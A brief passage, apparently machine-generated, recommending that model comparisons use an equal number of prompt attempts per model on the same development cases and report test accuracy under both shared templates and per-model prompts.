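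To compare models fairly, evaluators should try the same number of prompts for each model on the same development cases. The report should state that number and give each model's test accuracy under both a shared set of templates and the prompt developed for that model.
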